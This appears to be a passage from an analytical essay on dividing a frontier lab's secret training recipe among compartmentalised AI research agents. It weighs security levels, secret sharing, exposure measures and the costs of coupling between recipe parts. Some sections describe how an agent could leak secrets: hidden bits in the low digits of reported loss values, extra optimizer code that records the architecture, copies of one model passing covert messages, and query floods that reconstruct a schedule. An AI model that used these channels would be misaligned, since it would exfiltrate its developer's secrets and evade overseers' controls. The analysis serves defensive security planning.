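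RAND shows how this might work among people at a fictional company, FrontierOrg. Dr. Chen, who works on data, needs to know how the efficiency of a secret training recipe depends on the make-up of the data. If the company has no compartments, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At level 1, the lowest of RAND's five security levels, the company encrypts and logs its messages, but any employee can still open the recipe. Compartments begin at level 2:

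- Level 2 relies on informal need-to-know. Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. Only custom and good judgement stop the team from sending everything.
- Level 3 gives each compartment a list of members and a meaningless codeword, ALPINE for the recipe and SUMMIT for the data. The login system enforces the lists. An ALPINE researcher sends the summary through a logged channel, and monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before.
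- Level 4 gives each compartment its own encryption keys, so that control of every SUMMIT server does not unlock ALPINE's files. Two ALPINE members must approve the summary, which carries a mark identifying its recipient. The operating system tags any document that Dr. Chen bases on it and restricts where she can send it.
- Level 5 separates buildings, networks, suppliers and staff. Dr. Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators without clearance for the technical content, two researchers write the answer, and a security officer reviews it. The summary then crosses on a removable drive under a two-person rule.

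Dr. Chen gets much the same summary at every level from 2 to 5. The higher levels make it harder to steal anything else and easier to trace a leak, but whoever writes the summary still has to judge whether it reveals the technique. RAND claims that an attacker who takes over all of SUMMIT's computers at level 5 learns nothing about ALPINE, which is a slight exaggeration because SUMMIT holds the summary.

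### The same question between agents

Suppose the company's secret schedule saves most of the computer code for the last tenth of the training run. To decide what text to collect next, the data agent fills in a form with three possible mixtures. The company starts a new instance in the schedule compartment, and that instance reads the schedule and past results and returns a ranking of the mixtures. A program checks that the reply fits the form, logs it and passes it to the data agent. The company then shuts the instance down.

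If the form allows free text, the reply might explain that more code is worth having because the schedule saves it for the end. That would be helpful but would reveal the secret. Language models tend to explain their answers, so they could probably make this mistake easily. A ranking alone avoids it but leaves the data agent without a reason, as the colonel at Oak Ridge wanted Feynman to leave the plant's staff.

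The data agent can also keep asking about more mixtures. A human researcher might send a question every few weeks, but an agent could send a thousand overnight and work out the schedule from the answers. The company therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as what each reply contains.

Some of RAND's controls are easier to apply to agents than to people, though this doesn't mean the research would still work under them. An agent system can easily meet the literal terms of level 5's ban on working in more than one top compartment, because the company can create an instance for one compartment and delete it afterwards. A new instance also doesn't need the cooling-off period required for people who transfer.

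Other controls become weaker. Alerts about unusual transfers are useful when transfers are rare, but thousands of agents might trigger more than a security team can read. A hidden mark can still trace a leak to an instance, though the prospect of being caught may not deter that instance. RAND also suggests planting slightly altered recipes at level 4 to identify leakers, but an agent that receives a false learning rate will use it in its experiments.

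### Assembling the parts at runtime

Dr. Chen's story ends with the summary, but a training run still has to combine ALPINE's recipe with SUMMIT's data. For this, RAND introduces "just-in-time coalescing", or runtime assembly, at level 3. The company stores the parts separately, has a machine combine them for one job, and then removes the combined copy or restricts access to it.

In the six-part example, the data agent submits a job containing its new filter and the identifiers of the other parts it needs. The assembly program checks that the agent is allowed to run this combination. It then fetches the encrypted parts, decrypts them in the memory of the training machines and starts the job. The company could also split the decryption key so that several compartments must each contribute a piece. RAND recommends this technique, called threshold cryptography, for the most sensitive secrets.

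Runtime assembly protects the recipe best when no job is running. A large training run can last for months, and a company runs small ones constantly, so the complete recipe may be in some machine's memory nearly all the time. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) surveys one possible protection, confidential computing. The hardware hides a program's memory even from the server's administrators, and it can prove to an outside party which program is running. But this does not protect the recipe from the program's own code, which the agents write.

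An optimizer must receive the weights to update them, so a few extra lines in its code could record the names, sizes and order of the layers, which would reveal much of the architecture. The data filter is easier to isolate because the company can run it beforehand and deliver only the cleaned text. The architecture, optimizer and systems code exchange so much data at every step that running them separately would be slow, so the company has to inspect an agent's code for these parts before running it and limit what the job can send out.

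### Returning results and ending the instance

A test job might return the model's final error, a few benchmark scores and the running time. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends that logging tools remove secrets before they return anything to an agent. Crash reports need the same filtering, because an error message often includes the line of code that failed, which may belong to another compartment.

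Even permitted numbers can carry a hidden message. Suppose a job reports the model's error to eight digits at each of 1,000 steps, and the last four digits are mostly noise. Code written to leak information could replace those four digits with other data. Four digits hold $\log_2 10^4 \approx 13$ bits, so the whole report could carry about 13,000 bits, or some 1,600 characters, which is plenty for an idea that fits in two sentences. Rounding the numbers to four digits before the agent sees them would prevent this, though the agent could then miss small improvements.

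When the task ends, the company cancels the instance's credentials, deletes its workspace and discards its context. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* describes clearing an agent's local files, except for its login details and a minimal configuration, before each independent run.

Ending instances early may also help against manipulation. Mao and colleagues tested their defence against an attacker who exploited the relationships between agents to obtain private information. In one set of tests, the defence succeeded 81% of the time at turn 5 of the conversation and 55% at turn 50. Without it, the figures were 34% and 28%. A different attack, which confused the agents about who had authority, gained little from a longer conversation.

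Deleting an agent instance does not remove what it learned if that knowledge is also stored elsewhere. In *Forage V2*, one agent read the other's hidden script, and the system saved what it learned as ordinary experience that later runs could use.

### Copies of the same model

Level 4's rule that two people must approve a transfer relies on them making different mistakes. If each wrongly approves 2% of the summaries that reveal too much, and their errors are independent, both will approve only $0.02^2 = 0.04\%$ of them. Two copies of one model would often make the same mistake, and in the worst case both would approve the same 2%. The company could use another developer's model as the second approver, but would have to show it the summaries. It could also keep a person as the second approver, but human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic.

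Copies of the same model in different compartments might also find it easier to pass hidden messages to each other, because each could guess how the other would hide one without having agreed on a code.

Starting at level 2, RAND recommends that a company review any use of its secret techniques as training data and use the resulting models only within the same security boundary. If the boundary is a single compartment, a model trained on all six techniques should not work in any compartment. The company would have to either keep the techniques out of its research agents' training data, which would make the agents less familiar with its code, or train a separate model for each compartment.

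## How much a part of the recipe reveals

If an attacker captures one of the company's six agents and reads everything that agent can see, the attacker still lacks most of the recipe. The damage depends on how useful the captured part is by itself. The company cannot make each part useless on its own, as cryptographers can when they divide a secret, because an agent has to read a part to improve it.

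### Pieces that reveal nothing

Suppose the company splits a one-bit secret, such as whether an experiment worked, between Alice and Bob. It tosses a fair coin and gives Alice the result, 0 or 1. It gives Bob the opposite number if the experiment worked and the same number if it failed. Alice's number is only a coin toss, so she learns nothing about the experiment from it. Bob learns nothing from his either, because it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether or not the experiment worked. But if they compare numbers, they can tell that the experiment worked if the numbers differ and failed if they match.

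*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) extended this to larger secrets and larger groups. It opens with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up the documents of a secret project so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With padlocks this takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, while Shamir's method needs only one number per scientist.

In a $(k, n)$ threshold scheme, any $k$ of the $n$ pieces recover the secret, while $k-1$ pieces leave every possible value of it equally likely. The company writes the secret as a number $D$ and picks a polynomial with random coefficients $a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}$:

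$$q(x) = D + a_1x + \dots + a_{k-1}x^{k-1}$$

Person $i$ receives the value $q(i)$. All arithmetic is modulo a prime $p$ larger than both $D$ and $n$, which means keeping only the remainder after division by $p$. Any $k$ of these values determine the polynomial, and its value at $x=0$ is the secret.

Say $k=2$, $p=11$, the secret is 7 and the random coefficient is 4, so $q(x)=7+4x$. The first three people receive 0, 4 and 8. Together, the first two can work out that the line rises by 4 at each step, so at $x=0$ it must be $-4$, which is 7 modulo 11. The first person alone knows only that the line passes through 0 at $x=1$. Exactly one such line exists for each of the eleven possible secrets, and all eleven are equally likely.

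Threshold cryptography uses this kind of division to protect a recipe in storage. In one of Shamir's examples, which resembles runtime assembly, a machine for signing company cheques accepts any three executives' cards, rebuilds the signing key from them and later destroys the key. But dividing the recipe this way doesn't help with the research itself, because an agent couldn't improve the optimizer using only a random-looking piece of it.

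### Putting a value on a part

Counting the parts, files or lines of code in a view says little about how much a thief would gain from it. It is better to measure exposure by value. Let $M(S)$ be the compute multiplier that a set of parts $S$ gives someone who otherwise uses public methods. If $R$ is the full recipe and $V$ is the set of parts in the captured view, the exposure is

$$E(V) = \frac{\log M(V)}{\log M(R)}$$

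This share is 0 if the view adds nothing to public methods and 1 if it reveals the whole advantage. It uses logarithms because the multipliers of independent parts multiply, so their logarithms add and the shares sum to 100%. A thief who has $V$ needs $M(R)/M(V)$ times as much computation as the owner to reach the same result.

With invented multipliers, the six parts might look like this:

| Part | Multiplier | Share of the logarithmic gain | Computation a thief with only this part needs, relative to the owner |
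|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | 2.0 | 30% | 5.2 times |
| Architecture | 1.5 | 17% | 7.0 times |
| Optimizer | 1.3 | 11% | 8.1 times |
| Schedule | 1.2 | 8% | 8.7 times |
| Post-training | 1.6 | 20% | 6.6 times |
| Systems | 1.4 | 14% | 7.5 times |

The full recipe has a multiplier of about 10.5. Even the most valuable part gives away only about 30% of the logarithmic gain, so division protects this recipe fairly well against the capture of one part. (Putting all six on one scale is a simplification, since a systems technique may save time without saving any arithmetic.)

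The protection weakens steadily as the thief captures more of the recipe. The data filter and post-training method together have a multiplier of 3.2, so a thief with both needs 3.3 times the owner's computation. A thief with every piece except the schedule needs only 20% more computation than the owner, whereas in a threshold scheme that required all six pieces, a thief with five would have nothing.

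Sanitized summaries can also greatly increase the exposure. The systems agent reads its own part in full and receives summaries of the architecture, the optimizer and the post-training method. If the summaries reveal nothing useful, what it sees is worth 14% of the gain. If each summary reveals the technique it describes, what it sees is worth $1.4 \times 1.5 \times 1.3 \times 1.6 \approx 4.4$, or 63% of the gain. The systems agent would then be the best one to capture, even though it seemed to hold one of the less valuable parts.

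### When one part matters most, or two work only together

Now suppose the data filter alone supplies a factor of 5 out of the 10.5. It then accounts for about 68% of the logarithmic gain, and a thief who captures the data agent needs only 2.1 times the owner's computation. The other parts together supply the remaining factor of 2.1, so dividing them from one another achieves very little. The company would do better to put most of its security effort into protecting the data filter. It could try to divide the filter further, but this won't work if the filter's value lies in one idea that fits in two sentences.

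Some parts may have no value on their own. Suppose the architecture and the optimizer together give a multiplier of 1.95, but neither gives anything without the other. A thief would have to capture both to get their 28% of the logarithmic gain. In terms of immediate value, this pair is like Alice's and Bob's numbers.

Half of a working design can reveal a lot about the other half. Someone who has read an unusual architecture can guess what kind of optimizer would suit it and run experiments to find one, whereas a single share in a secret-sharing scheme leaves every possible secret equally likely. Splitting the architecture and optimizer between agents also makes the company's own research harder, since an agent that improves one without the other may see no benefit.

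Because components can interact in this way, a company has to measure exposure by adding the captured parts to public methods, as a thief would. Companies usually measure a component's worth by removing it from the full recipe and seeing how much worse the result gets, but this can overstate or understate what a thief would gain. Removing either half of the pair loses the whole factor of 1.95, so this test would attribute 28% of the gain to each half, although a thief with only one half gets nothing. If two techniques fix the same problem, removing either one makes no difference because the other still works, but a thief who steals either one gets the full benefit.

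### Where past gains came from

Outsiders don't know how much each method in a company's private recipe improves efficiency, but published research gives some idea of how uneven such gains can be. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took an earlier estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which methods were responsible.

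Researchers replaced individual components of a small modern language model with older versions and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the changes increased the computation by less than a factor of 1.5. Swapping one common learning-rate schedule for another, for example, made almost no difference.

Two changes mattered much more, especially in large models. One was the move from the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward, to the Transformer, which uses attention to compare the words in a passage directly. In the team's reconstruction, this move accounts for 72% of the gain, measured logarithmically, at the scale of 2023's models. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. Together, the two changes account for 88%.

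So the invented recipe in which one part supplies 5 out of 10.5 is not an extreme case. If one part of that recipe held 72% of the gain, that part's multiplier would be about 5.4. The Chinchilla result also shows that a valuable secret can be short. The rule is to increase the model's size and the amount of text in equal proportion as the budget grows, and an agent that needs the rule has to know all of it.

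Gundlach and colleagues also checked whether the gains multiply. The product of the individual gains was 21.7, but all the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9. Since they measured each component by removing it from a modern model, the gap probably means that some components help more when the others are present. A thief who added one of these to an old recipe would then gain less than the measured figure suggests. This is mildly good news for division, but the models were very small and the study doesn't test stolen parts directly.

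The value of a part also depends on how much computation the thief has. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8 times at one level of error and 29 times at a lower one, which takes more computation to reach. The estimate for 2023's models is 352 times. A small company that stole the design would therefore gain much less than a large one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses an extreme version of this as

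$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

where $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training computation. Under this formula, a thief with $T=10$ does no better with algorithms of quality 100 than with algorithms of quality 10.

This makes it harder for the company to decide which compartment needs the most protection. If it judges its techniques by small proxy runs, it may underrate the one that matters most in the final model, and could then put that technique in a loosely guarded compartment.

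*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the evidence for this dependence on scale conclusive, which seems too strong. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the results for 2023 extrapolate far beyond that size. These results depend heavily on how well LSTMs would have scaled, which few people have studied. The experiments also leave out changes to the training data and most of post-training. Even with the extrapolation, Gundlach and colleagues explain a gain of 3,360 times, which leaves a factor of 6.5 that could come from better data or many smaller improvements.

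One company's lead over its rivals also differs from eleven years of public progress, because the rivals already have the Transformer. The lead may consist of fifty small improvements, in which case dividing the research would hide more than the historical pattern suggests, or it may include one idea as good as attention. A company can estimate this itself, but it may be wrong about how its techniques behave at larger scales.

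### A recipe in sixteen tokens

An attacker who controls an agent may be able to send out only a short message. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) measured how much of a recipe such a message could carry. They wanted to explain why researchers can tune models against the same test data for years without fitting its peculiarities, not to study secrecy. They argued that good training strategies are simple enough to describe very briefly, which leaves little room for those peculiarities.

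The experiment used three roles, all played by Claude Opus:

- The explorer edited a training script, trained a model, received its score on data it couldn't see, and tried again. The team recorded a checkpoint whenever it reached a new best score.
- The compressor read the explorer's logs and best script and described the strategy within a fixed limit, such as 32 tokens. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads.) Other agents could check its draft for gaps up to four times.
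- The reproducer was a new instance that received the description, the training data and some starter code. It had no access to the explorer's scripts, logs or scores, and its instructions ruled out tuning the model.

The eight tasks, which included image classification, language modelling and predicting people's income from census data, had 41 checkpoints in total. With descriptions limited to 32 tokens, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, at 38 checkpoints. Doubling the limit to 64 tokens gave the same count. All three failures were on image classification.

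The descriptions were dense. One for a language model began "12L 768 6h128", meaning twelve layers, a width of 768 and six attention heads of size 128. A fresh instance could understand this because it had the same background knowledge as the instance that wrote it.

Bertran and colleagues further shortened the description of one language-model strategy, which had about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. They gave five reproducers a description at each length from 64 tokens down to 4. Performance held at 16 tokens and dropped sharply at 8. The 8-token description no longer included the batch size (how much text the model processes before each update), the relative size of one kind of layer, or a method of keeping attention stable.

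Sixteen tokens are too few to list 30 choices, and the ones left out either mattered little or were easy for a capable agent to guess. A company could therefore hide half the settings in its recipe and still reveal nearly all of the recipe's value. It might also protect a good deal of that value by hiding only three settings, if they matter and are hard to guess, at least until a thief searched for them.

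To test whether a capable agent could produce a good model without any description, the team ran a control on six of the eight tasks in which reproducers received a blank description. These reproducers did about as well as the explorer's first attempt. On the language-modelling task, they averaged 1.190 bits per byte, a measure of error, against 1.182 for the explorer's first checkpoint. None came close to the later checkpoints, so the descriptions did account for the improvement.

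However, the 5% margin is too loose to show this on every task. In classifying film reviews by sentiment, agents with a blank description averaged 91.1% accuracy, while the explorer reached 94.3% in a companion experiment where it learned only whether each attempt had improved. A blank description would therefore pass the 5% test on this task, and it would also pass on the income task. These two tasks supply eight of the 38 successes. A task with artificial gene data gives more convincing evidence, because agents with blank descriptions reached about 62% accuracy and the explorer reached about 75% in the companion experiment.

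These tasks differ greatly from reproducing a frontier training recipe. Each training run on a graphics chip lasted only five to ten minutes, and the strategies mostly combined published techniques. Naming a published technique takes one or two tokens, but an unpublished technique would need a longer description because a fresh instance would not recognise any name for it. The reproducer was also given the training data, whereas a company's data may be one of the most valuable parts of its recipe.

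The study also tested strategies that a short description could not convey. The team gave explorers direct access to the test examples and told them to maximise their scores by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score on those examples was more than 10% better than on fresh data. When reproducers received 128-token descriptions of these strategies, they lost the advantage in all 38 cases. The advantage depended on the examples themselves, which were far too large to fit in the descriptions. By the same reasoning, a thief could not fit a carefully cleaned collection of text into a sentence, though the rule for cleaning it might fit.

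A limit on the length of messages between compartments therefore protects data and large codebases much better than ideas. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, so a 32-token description carries at most about 530 bits. The test report with unrounded numbers could carry 13,000 hidden bits, enough for more than twenty such descriptions.

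### Chips from two factories

Chip designers have tried dividing a design between parties that don't trust each other, and researchers have measured how well this works. Most design companies cannot afford an advanced factory, so they send their complete designs to another company's, where a dishonest employee could copy them. Split manufacturing divides the design to try to prevent this.

A chip has a layer of transistors at the bottom and several layers of metal wiring above it. In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted factory makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring. A trusted factory then adds the upper wiring, which is easier to make and needs only older equipment. The first factory sees every transistor but not all the connections between them. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) reports that several teams have made working chips this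 way, with almost no faults and a performance loss of about 5%.

*Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2013) showed that someone at the first factory could often work out the missing wiring. Layout software places connected components close together because short wires are faster. For each loose end, the attacker rules out impossible connections, such as one that joins two inputs or creates a loop the circuit would not contain, and then chooses the nearest remaining partner. This recovered 96% of the missing connections on average.

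Their circuits were tiny by modern standards, and later attacks did much worse on bigger ones:

| Test circuit | Logic gates | Clues the attacker used | Hidden connections recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| c17 | 6 | Distance | 100% |
| c7552 | 3,513 | Distance | 94% |
| b18 | 94,249 | Distance, direction of loose wires, timing and electrical limits | 17% |
| Superblue 1 | 847,000 | Position of the components | 5% |

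The rows differ in the attack used as well as in size. The low figures also understate what an attacker learns. Another attack on Superblue 1 chose the right partner less than 1% of the time, but included it in its list of candidates 82% of the time. An attacker who can test the candidates therefore has much less work to do.

If the attacker can also buy a finished chip, software can easily test possible wirings against the chip's behaviour and discard those that don't match. Perez and Pagliarini report that this recovered a working equivalent of every circuit tested, including the one with 94,249 gates. The recovered wiring sometimes differed from the original, but a pirate only needs a circuit that works the same way. Someone who steals part of a training recipe doesn't need to recover the original either. They can fill the gaps with guesses, train small models to see which guesses work,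 and use the company's released model as a target. This would be slower and less reliable than recovering a circuit, because each guess costs far more to test than a chip connection.

The chip's visible layers leak information because the designer optimised them together with the hidden ones. The parts of a training recipe are also designed together, so an agent that sees one part can learn something about another compartment without receiving any messages from it. A schedule that lowers the learning rate over a fixed number of steps shows how long the run lasts, and together with the batch size it gives the amount of training text. The shapes of an architecture's layers may suggest how the systems code divides them among the training chips.

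Defences try to make the visible part less informative, usually by making it less efficient. Rajendran and colleagues proposed swapping some connection points so that the nearest partner is often the wrong one. On the 3,513-gate circuit, this only reduced the share of connections attackers recovered from 94% to 91%, although the connections they got wrong were meant to spoil the circuit's output. *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* (2018) notes that attackers could still recover 87% of connections on average under one published defence.

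Stronger defences add more overhead. Moving all the wires of one small circuit into the hidden layers increased their total length by 477%. A more selective version cut the distance attack's success to zero on two circuits, but used 8–17% more area and 9–13% more power. Another method, which scrambles the design before layout and corrects it in the hidden wiring, also cut the attack's success to zero, with overheads below 10%. These results are encouraging, but they come from circuits of at most a few thousand gates and an attack the defenders already knew about.

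The scrambling method would be hard to apply to AI research. The first factory can build a misleading layout without understanding it, because the trusted factory corrects the connections before anyone uses the chip. A research agent has to draw conclusions from what it sees, so a misleading optimizer or a false learning rate would spoil its experiments.

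## Why data, architecture and training settings are hard to optimise separately

An isolated agent can reach the wrong conclusion even when everything it sees is accurate. A new architecture may beat the old one only at a higher learning rate, and an agent that cannot change the learning rate will reject it. This is an example of coupling, which means that the best choice for one part of a recipe depends on the choices made for the others. Coupling makes divided research less effective. It also weakens secrecy, because a setting tuned to suit a hidden part can reveal something about that part.

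### Two changes that only work together

Let $L(d, a, s)$ be the loss, the model's average error at predicting text, after training with data $d$, architecture $a$ and settings $s$. If each part contributed separately, so that $L(d,a,s) = f(d) + g(a) + h(s)$, three isolated agents could each minimise one term and the assembly program could join their answers. If the parts are coupled, the best $s$ changes with $d$ or $a$. Each agent may then have the best choice for its own part, given what the others currently use, even though changing two parts at once would lower the loss.

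An invented example with two architectures and two learning rates shows the problem:

| | Low learning rate | High learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old architecture | 3.00 | 3.10 |
| New architecture | 3.05 | 2.90 |

The company starts with the old architecture and the low rate, which score 3.00. The architecture agent tries the new architecture at the low rate, gets 3.05 and rejects it. The settings agent tries the high rate on the old architecture, gets 3.10 and rejects that. Both agents are right about what they tested, but neither tries the new architecture at the high rate, which scores 2.90. Repeating the process doesn't help, because each agent starts again from the old architecture and the low rate.

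The size of the interaction is the gap between the combined result and what the two separate results would predict:

$$I = L_{\text{new, high}} - L_{\text{new, low}} - L_{\text{old, high}} + L_{\text{old, low}} = 2.90 - 3.05 - 3.10 + 3.00 = -0.25$$

If the effects simply added up, $I$ would be zero and the combination would score 3.15.

Agents working separately can sometimes still find a good combination of coupled changes. If the new architecture scored 2.95 at the low rate, the architecture agent would adopt it, and the settings agent would find the 2.90 when it next tested the high rate. This works only if the settings agent repeats old tests whenever another part changes. Two changes can also each help alone but do harm together, in which case both agents report an improvement that disappears when the company combines their work.

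The assembly program could find the 2.90 by running all four combinations, without anyone reading both parts. But with six parts and ten options for each, testing one change at a time takes 55 runs, testing every pair of changes takes 1,270, and testing every combination takes a million. Someone has to guess which combinations to run, and the best guesses probably come from knowing what is in the parts.

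### Kaplan and Chinchilla

The most expensive known case of coupling in language models is how to divide a computing budget $C$ between the model's number of weights, $N$, and its number of training tokens, $D$. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the best $N$ grows as $C^{0.73}$. Two years later the DeepMind team that trained Chinchilla found that it grows as $C^{0.5}$. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Kaplan's result had meanwhile led developers to put more of their budgets into bigger models.

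Kaplan's and Chinchilla's rules for choosing model size are hard to tell apart in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues write Kaplan's rule as $N = 3.6 \times 10^{-6}\, C^{0.73}$, where $N$ is the number of weights and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common version of Chinchilla's rule is 20 training tokens per weight. With a budget of $10^{19}$ operations, Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 270 million weights and Chinchilla's gives 290 million. With the budget that trained Chinchilla, $5.88 \times 10^{23}$ operations, Kaplan's rule gives about 800 billion weights and Chinchilla's gives 70 billion.

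Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, explained the disagreement with over 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million weights. They reproduced Kaplan's set-up and then corrected it step by step. On one of their two datasets, the exponent changed as follows:

| Experiment | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
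| Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the decay of the learning rate to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Instead, keep the rate constant after warmup and tune the optimizer for each model size | 0.50 |

(Kaplan's raw result was 0.88. The published 0.73 included a correction for batch size.)

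The first correction only fixes an accounting error, but the warmup correction involves coupling. Kaplan's warmup, the initial rise in the learning rate, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of model size, which was longer than the entire best run for some small models. Those models needed extra text to complete the warmup, so small models appeared to need more text than they did. The batch size was also fixed, at about half a million tokens, which left the small models with only a few hundred updates. Nobody was studying these settings, but they changed the answer to a question about architecture and data.

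Going by these exponents, the settings account for about 60% of the gap between the first row and the last. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes more of the gap to how Kaplan counted weights and to the small scale of the experiments, so the exact share is in dispute. Isolation was not the cause, since Kaplan's team could see and change every part of the recipe and still missed the problem. But Porian and colleagues found it by examining the accounting, the schedule and the optimizer together, which would be difficult for an agent that received two of the three as opaque identifiers.

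The same experiments contain two examples of weak coupling. Lowering the learning rate over the run reduced the loss substantially, even for the larger models, but barely changed the best balance between model size and amount of training text. An agent working only on the learning-rate schedule could have found that improvement without knowing how the company allocated its budget. Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer on only one dataset, and the same settings gave an exponent of 0.52 on the other. Both datasets were English web text, though, so this is poor evidence about what happens when a company adds a lot of code or mathematics. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also finds that the Chinchilla guidance still holds after various changes to its method and results.

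### New architectures with old settings

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 40 published changes to the Transformer on a model with 223 million weights. The team kept the training settings fixed, except that two variants used a different optimizer. Most of the changes did not help, and many of those that did were either minor or came from the codebase the team was using.

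The team tested whether the fixed settings were to blame by trying 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Its initial loss was 2.40, against 2.182 for the ordinary Transformer. Only two configurations improved on that, and the best reached 2.265, recovering about 60% of the difference. But the successful configurations made the model slightly larger and reduced the number of repetitions from 16 to 2, which removes much of what made the design distinctive.

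Narang and colleagues argued that a useful change should work without special settings, and that if settings were the main problem, more of the changes should have worked by chance with the settings used. This is reasonable advice for researchers choosing which changes to adopt. It doesn't show that coupling is rare, because an experiment with fixed settings cannot distinguish a bad idea from a good one that needs a different learning rate.

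Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes on models of 1.2 billion and 3 billion weights, again without tuning for each change. An architecture agent that can use the company's optimizer and schedule but not alter them would be in a similar position. At the smaller size, only two changes beat the baseline on a set of 12 benchmarks by a statistically significant margin after correcting for the number of tests.

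One of the two, HybridNorm, then failed at 3 billion weights. Training broke down in all three attempts, between steps 2,800 and 3,500, soon after the learning rate peaked. The larger model had 28 layers instead of 24, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to a known instability that grows with depth. They acknowledge that different settings might have made HybridNorm and the two other changes that failed at this size work. An agent allowed to lower the learning rate could have tested whether doing so prevented the failure.

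Their results also give a rough test of whether improvements add up. QK-Norm rescales the numbers that attention compares, and Selective Attention lets the model mask out distracting words. In the 3-billion-weight models, QK-Norm raised average accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and Selective Attention by 1.1, but the two together raised it by only 1.2. In the smaller models, the combination did worse than either change alone. The two changes may partly fix the same problem. The evidence is weak, because each of the larger models had only one run and a low baseline score would have inflated all three gains.

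An architecture agent also needs the right measurements. Replacing attention's usual softmax function with a sigmoid increased the loss by only 2.4% but cut average accuracy by 16 points. If the company kept its benchmarks in another compartment and returned only the loss, this change would look nearly harmless to the agent.

### Optimizers and their settings

The worst place to divide a recipe is probably between an optimizer and its settings. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. Earlier papers had claimed that new optimizers trained models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard one. The study found that a better learning rate alone could also double AdamW's speed in a recipe that many of those papers had used as their baseline. When every optimizer was properly tuned,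 the largest speedup over AdamW was 1.4 times, and it shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights.

Comparing optimizers at the same settings is also unfair, because each works best at different ones. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, works best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer. In one test, doubling the learning rate of an optimizer called Soap from its best value eliminated its advantage over a rival. An agent that had to evaluate new optimizers with AdamW's settings would therefore reject some good ones. A company would also adopt some poor optimizers if it compared them with a badly tuned AdamW.

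The best optimizer also depends on the amount of data. Muon performed best when the models trained on up to four times the Chinchilla amount of text, but Soap and another optimizer, Kron, overtook it at eight times. The choice may also depend on the hardware. A study by Semenov and colleagues ranked Muon below two optimizers that average out noise. Wen and colleagues suspect this is largely because Semenov's team used small batches, which suited its one to eight chips, while Wen's team used 128 smaller chips that needed large batches to be fully used. If Wen's team is right, a decision in the systems compartment can change which optimizer performs best.

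Wen and colleagues searched for good settings much as a group of isolated agents taking turns would. They varied one setting while holding the rest at their current best values, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. In one example, a longer warmup reduced the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and then a smaller batch reduced it to 3.263. They call the result a "coordinate-wise local optimum", meaning that no single change improves it. The old architecture at the low learning rate is also a local optimum of this kind. They later predicted good settings for a larger model and came within 0.003 of a full search's result, but the full search also changed one setting at a time, so it would have missed the same combinations.

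Their results also suggest that some of the research could be divided. Many settings had little effect, and most of those that mattered kept the same best value as the models and datasets grew. AdamW needed new values for four settings at different scales, while Muon and Kron needed a new value only for the learning rate. A company that wants to divide its research might therefore prefer an optimizer that requires less retuning, even if it is slightly slower. But Wen and colleagues varied only the size of the model and the amount of text, so they did not test whether Muon also needs little retuning when the architecture changes.

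### One setting that depends on four others

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained hundreds of models to find out how the best weight decay, $\lambda$, depends on the batch size $B$, the learning rate $\eta$, the model size $N$ and the amount of text $D$. They used the quantity

$$\tau = \frac{B}{\eta \lambda D}$$

which measures roughly what fraction of the training run still influences the final weights. The best $\tau$ was about 1 when the model had one token of text per weight, and it fell roughly as $(D/N)^{-0.5}$ as the text increased. Rounding their fitted numbers to these values and solving for $\lambda$ gives

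$$\lambda_{\text{best}} \approx \frac{B}{\eta\sqrt{ND}}$$

An agent setting weight decay would therefore need information from the systems, schedule, architecture and data compartments. If the data team collects four times as much text and the batch size stays the same, the best weight decay halves. But the best batch size also grows with the amount of text, roughly as $D^{0.4}$. If another agent raises the batch size by the corresponding factor of 1.74, the best weight decay falls by only 13%, so an agent that knows about the extra text but not the larger batch will reduce weight decay too much.

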